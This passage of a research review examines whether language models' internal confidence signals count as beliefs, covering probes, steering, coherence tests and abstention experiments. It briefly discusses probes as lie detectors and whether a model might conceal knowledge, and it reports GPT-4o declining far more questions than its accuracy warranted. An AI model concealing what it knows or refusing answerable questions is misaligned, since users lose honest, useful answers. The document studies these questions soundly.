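A successful correction proves that researchers can make a model's output match a target confidence level, but not that the model had that confidence beforehand. For example, a researcher could use Miao and Ungar's curve to make Mistral's ratings match the number of words in each question, as long as that number fell within the range that steering can reach. The ratings would match only because the researcher had supplied the lengths.

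Miao and Ungar conclude that poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", meaning that the model has the right information but doesn't use it when it states its confidence. Their results are compatible with this, but the probe may have detected difficulty that any model could recognise, and Miao and Ungar built the link between the probe's output and the rating. One test would be to run the same steering with targets taken from another model's hidden states or from a text embedding of the question. If calibration were just as good, the correction wouldn't depend on anything specific to the model being steered.

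Ji and colleagues' target is more closely tied to the model because it comes from the spread of the model's own answers. But the researchers calculate the entropy and set the steering strength for each question, so the hedge in the corrected answer reflects their measurement of the model's consistency. That may be useful to a reader even if the model would not have hedged without steering.

An edit that is the same for every question could provide stronger evidence, because it contains nothing about the individual question and so can't indicate which questions are hard. If such an edit raised AUROC on new questions, the model must already have contained information that separates right answers from wrong ones, and the edit would have made the ratings reflect more of it. Zhao and colleagues have the right kind of intervention for this test, but they would need to compare the AUROC of the ratings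 before and after the edit. They would also need to do the same with random edits of equal size, since even a random edit could break ties among ratings that cluster at 90 or 95.

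## What it would take to call the signal a belief

A model's hidden states can contain information about which of its answers are right even if the model has no beliefs about them. Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence*. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow is 70% sure of it, which helps explain why they pack an umbrella.

Calibration alone doesn't show that a signal is a credence. Suppose a weather station prints "30% chance of rain" every morning because it rained on 30% of the days in its records. If the climate stays the same, the forecasts are calibrated. But the number stays at 30% when dark clouds gather, and nothing else the station does depends on it. Platt scaling produces the same kind of number from an embedding direction that has no relation to the outcome, because it gives every input roughly the base rate.

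### What researchers attribute to a model

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence usually mean it literally. Lin and colleagues' warning about imitated calibration, for example, makes sense only if imitated confidence differs from real confidence. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. A probe that predicts whether statements are true shows that the hidden states carry information about truth, but not that the model believes the statements, because the probe would also work if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth.

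Keeling and Street also doubt that the usual measurements would reveal a model's credences if it had any. When a model states its confidence, the number is randomly sampled from several it could have given. The spread of repeated answers depends on the sampling settings. They suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, usually 1, with no tokens excluded. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the share of samples giving an answer match the model's credence in that answer.

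Token probabilities have a different problem, which is that they are assigned to words, while a credence is a degree of confidence in a claim. Suppose a model's next token after "Is it Bournemouth?" is "Yes" with a probability of 0.5, "No" with 0.1, "Probably" with 0.2 and "Unsure" with 0.2. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No" gives 0.83, but this ignores the 40% of the time that the model would hedge. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of the word "probably" with the degree of confidence that the word expresses.

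### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: its readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. For credences, this means a good result on a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.
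- *Coherence*: its readings roughly follow the rules of logic and probability, and they stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to produce its output, in the way an agent relies on a belief.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann developed these conditions after finding flaws in earlier truth probes. In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), they examined probes that other researchers had trained on statements without negation, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they tested the probes on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had also been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned a property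 that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

Adding negations to a probe's data helps separate truth from one property that correlates with it, but other properties are harder to separate. Researchers need settled facts to train and test a probe, and those facts also tend to be widely believed and easy to verify online. This is why Herrmann and Levinstein think accuracy alone can't show that a probe has identified a belief.

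Confidence signals that are more uniform can be less accurate. Directions for hedging and stated confidence carried over to new question sets better than directions for correctness did, but they mainly track what the model will say rather than whether its answer is correct. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because if a model tracked the truth separately in each subject, researchers would have no general way to read its beliefs. Better tools might find a common structure that a single linear probe misses.

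### Does a belief need an internal representation?

Many philosophers would not call the signal alone a belief. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to behave, and perhaps to think and feel, in suitable ways across many circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews this and other theories of belief and concludes that almost all of them would allow beliefs in language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act.

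In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a permissive view of belief. They inferred a single number from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They found that "belief" is a useful term for describing highly capable models, and that a single number generally predicted the responses of more capable models better than those of less capable ones.

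A model can fail this test if its hedges, ratings and choices each take a different number to predict. The five small Qwen2.5 models whose confidence depended strongly on how it was requested came close to failing this way. Smolin and Wilder's result suggests more capable models might do better.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation. They look for one because a language model offers less behavioural evidence than a person. Researchers can pay people for good forecasts, but a model can't receive money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and change all of a model's hidden states. The argument from limited behaviour is weaker for agents that make many decisions to reach a goal.

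The two views support different conclusions. If a credence of 70% predicts a wide range of a model's behaviour, a user can reasonably treat the model as 70% sure. Showing that a particular direction in the hidden states is the model's credence also requires the internal tests.

### Do a claim and its negation add up to 1?

Suppose a probe gives 0.7 to "Bournemouth is the 29th largest city in England" and 0.5 to "Bournemouth is not the 29th largest city in England". Exactly one of these is true, so the readings should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. Someone who used them as prices would pay 70p for a bet that returns £1 if the first statement is true, and 50p for the same bet on the second. They would spend £1.20, get back £1 whichever statement was true, and lose 20p.

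A researcher can force the readings to agree in at least two ways:

- Averaging the first reading with 1 minus the second gives (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.60.
- Dividing the first reading by the total gives 0.7 / 1.2 = 0.58.

Either result is coherent only because the researcher made it so. A study should therefore report the original sum.

Training a probe to be coherent causes the same problem. A method called Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels, looks for a direction whose readings p and q for two opposite statements minimise

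(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises incoherence and the second penalises indecision. For 0.7 and 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. A probe that gave 1 to one statement in each pair and 0 to the other would score a perfect 0, even if it chose between them at random. Herrmann and Levinstein also found this method fragile, and they note that many other properties, such as what most Westerners believe, are about as coherent as the model's beliefs.

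A probe can also give a claim and its negation probabilities that sum to 1 without any information about which is true. If a test set contains every claim together with its negation, exactly half of the statements are true. A probe that gives 0.5 to all of them is perfectly calibrated and coherent, so the researcher needs to report AUROC as well.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, propose a "contradiction index" for opposite statements. When a probe's readings for "yes" and "no" after each statement add up to 1, it is

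p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

For readings of 0.7 and 0.5, the index is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50. It is also 0.50 for readings of 0.5 and 0.5, which are coherent but undecided. The index therefore mixes contradiction with indecision, so the distance of p + q from 1 is a cleaner test of coherence.

Sadiekh and colleagues' control, which replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", is more useful for studies of confidence. If a probe's reading changes as much for "ttt" as for "not", the probe is responding to an extra token rather than to the negation.

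This test doesn't suit a hedging direction. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim has a credence of 0.3 in its negation, but they are equally unsure about both (the entropy is 0.61 nats in each case). A direction that tracks uncertainty should therefore have the same value for both statements. It can't be a credence by itself, because it doesn't indicate which statement the model favours.

A probe that reads confidence after an answer needs a slightly different test, in which the researcher adds up its readings for competing answers to one question. If "Bournemouth" gets 0.7 and "Poole" gets 0.5, the readings are incoherent, because at most one of the answers is right and the total shouldn't exceed 1. A combined claim, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", also shouldn't get a higher reading than either of its halves.

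### Deciding whether to answer

The use condition requires a signal to guide what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. The researchers first measured the model's confidence in its chosen answer as the probability it gave that option, recalibrated using other questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer.

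Without the fifth option, which let it decline to answer, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. With it, the model answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined the other 56.6%. Its confidence, measured beforehand, predicted which questions it would decline. The standardised effect of confidence was about ten times that of question difficulty, question wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to decline when its confidence was 77%.

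Still, confidence alone left much of the behaviour unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but this raised its accuracy on the rest only to 69.1%. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right ((63.7 − 30.0) / 56.6). The prompt probably contributed to this caution by warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

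To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector equal to the difference between its mean hidden states on two sets of questions. On 25 questions the model strongly preferred its answer to declining, and on another 25 the preference was weak. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. The added vectors were at most 6% as long as a typical hidden state.

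The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift of confidence from declining to answering, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma declined whenever the fifth option was the most probable, so moving probability away from that option is almost the same as declining less. The steering vector also came from prompts that offered the fifth option, so it may partly represent a general tendency to answer. A vector from the first round, when the model couldn't decline, would be a better test of confidence.

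Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told GPT-4o to decline if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Both the threshold and the confidence measured in the first round affected the decision, by similar amounts. The threshold at which the model was equally likely to answer or decline was about

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80% confidence this gives 46%, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at 80%. GPT-4o therefore combined its confidence with a new rule, as a person would with a belief, but it was much too cautious. This is good behavioural evidence that the model used its confidence, because the researchers measured that confidence before the model saw the rule.

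A signal may influence a model's decisions even if it poorly predicts whether the model's answers are correct. In Gemma, calibrated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.62. Stated confidence was worse at this, but in all four models it helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after controlling for calibrated confidence.

### Detecting and correcting mistakes

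*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* looked for use of the signal in a different decision. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, 75.5% of them correctly. The researchers then showed the model each answer, asked whether it was correct, and let it answer again. The model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted. Accuracy rose to 79.2%.

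A probe on the line break after the answer predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of behavioural measures. When the model changed a wrong answer, the probe also predicted whether the new one would be right, though only with an AUROC of 0.614. The behavioural measures did no better than chance at this.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages. They used a statistic called d′ to measure how well the model's verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. A d′ of 0 means the verdicts didn't separate them at all.

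| Intervention | d′ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.17 |
| Damage the answer tokens | 0.09 |
| Damage the answer tokens, then restore the line break in layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Average the last answer token in layer 27 | 0.82 |
| Average the last answer token and the line break in layer 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring the line break recovered (0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09), or 74%, of the lost ability, but averaging the line break alone had almost no effect in any layer. The model can use the information there, but doesn't depend on it as long as the last answer token carries similar information. A researcher who had averaged only the line break would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use it. As in the experiments on stated confidence, the restored state may also carry the answer itself, so the recovery doesn't prove that the state contains a separate judgement of the answer.

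### Response to evidence

A credence should change when relevant evidence arrives. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

A credence of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1 to 1. If a news article is three times as likely to appear when an event is coming as when it isn't, seeing the article should raise the odds to 3 to 1 and the credence to 0.75. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a language model must follow such rules for changing its credences over time to count as having beliefs, but they note that a model may update its beliefs temporarily in response to a prompt.

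*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a July 2026 study, tested the effect of changing the evidence. Its main model, an 8-billion-parameter forecaster, reads news articles before it predicts an event and states a probability that its answer is right. The researchers removed one real article at a time (1,303 cases) or inserted a misleading one (489 cases), then compared the change in the stated probability with the change in the output of a probe trained to predict whether the answer was correct.

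The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases, and the sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.57. When an article was removed, the size of the change in the stated probability had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the size of the change in the written reasoning. In 460 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, but the probe's reading still moved in the same direction as the stated probability 79% of the time.

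These results show that the internal signal responds to evidence, but the 84% measures agreement with the model's own forecast, not with the change the evidence justified. The forecaster adopted and openly cited the misleading article on 81% of questions, and it treated plausible articles as strong evidence regardless of their quality. A probe that closely tracks the forecast will also reproduce these mistakes.

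Although the probe was better calibrated, it separated right forecasts from wrong ones no better than the stated probabilities did (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758). In another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe did rank answers better (0.783 against 0.691).

Two other studies suggest that models often update by the wrong amount. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that true evidence led to high confidence and accuracy, but models responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence when it should have had no effect. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than those of a forecaster that always states the average rate.

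Researchers could test a confidence direction in the same way, by adding a relevant article to one copy of a prompt and an irrelevant article of the same length to another. The relevant article should move the reading by about as much as Bayes' rule requires, and the irrelevant one should not change it.

### Predicting the model's own answers

A hidden state can also carry information about what the model will do next. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, studied Llama 3.2 3B as it reasoned through ten algebra problems. At each token, they sampled many continuations and recorded how often each final answer appeared. They trained a linear probe to predict this distribution from the hidden state at that token.

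The error was measured with KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted distribution is exactly right. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. A probe on Llama's states reduced this to 0.11, and a probe on the states of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, reduced it to 0.19 on the same text. Most of the information was therefore available from the text, and Llama's own states added a little more. The training and test tokens also appear to come from the same texts, which would make the task easier.

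Zur and colleagues also found that steering worked best while several answers were still likely and largely stopped working once the model had settled on one. Across four problems, the average correlation between steering success and the original probability of the target answer was 0.64.

This is evidence that hidden states represent possible future answers, but a representation of what the model will write isn't yet a credence about the world. If a state predicts that the model will write "Bournemouth" in 70% of continuations, researchers still have to show that the same signal guides other behaviour, such as whether the model declines to answer or revises its answer.

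### When a probe and the output disagree

If a probe identifies the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, that doesn't necessarily mean the model knows the truth and is hiding it. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this interpretation on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate than the outputs in all six combinations of model and question set, by margins ranging from less than 1 percentage point to more than 20.

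Suppose an output gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.90 while a probe gives the right answer 0.55. The probe barely favors the right answer, so this is not a case of hidden confident knowledge. The probe is just better calibrated. Liu and colleagues found that most disagreements involved an uncertain probe or an uncertain output. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were rare on two question sets. They were more common on the third, but the probe also made more errors there.

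Some of the probes' advantage came from training on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two question sets and lost by 1.7 on the third. Probes and outputs also did well on different questions, and combining them beat the probe alone in four of the six cases.

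If a model writes "Bournemouth" without a hedge and a probe reads 0.55, the model has expressed its uncertainty badly, but this doesn't show that it concealed anything. Showing concealment would require a confident probe reading, a confident output that contradicts it, and evidence that the model uses the signal the probe reads.

### What each claim needs

None of these studies tested one signal against all the conditions. For instance, the confidence that guided Gemma's decision to decline was only weakly related to correctness. Studies should therefore state which of the following claims they make and provide the evidence for it.

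| Claim | Evidence needed | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The wording is decodable | A probe reads the hidden state before the hedge and predicts hedging on new questions, with refusals analysed separately | Accurate predictions on data where most "hedged" answers are refusals |
| The direction controls wording | Adding the direction increases hedging and subtracting it reduces hedging, more than random vectors of the same length do, while the answer stays the same | A probe that predicts hedging |
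| Accuracy is decodable | The signal ranks right answers above wrong ones on new questions, after controls for length, topic and difficulty | A low calibration error |
| The model uses the signal | Changing the signal changes a decision such as declining or revising an answer, and the researcher didn't derive the signal from that decision | A correlation between the signal and the decision |
| The model has a credence | One signal is accurate, works across subjects, guides decisions, gives coherent readings for related claims and responds appropriately to evidence. On the permissive view, one number that predicts the model's hedges, ratings and choices on new prompts is enough | Calibration, or steering that makes the output match a target |
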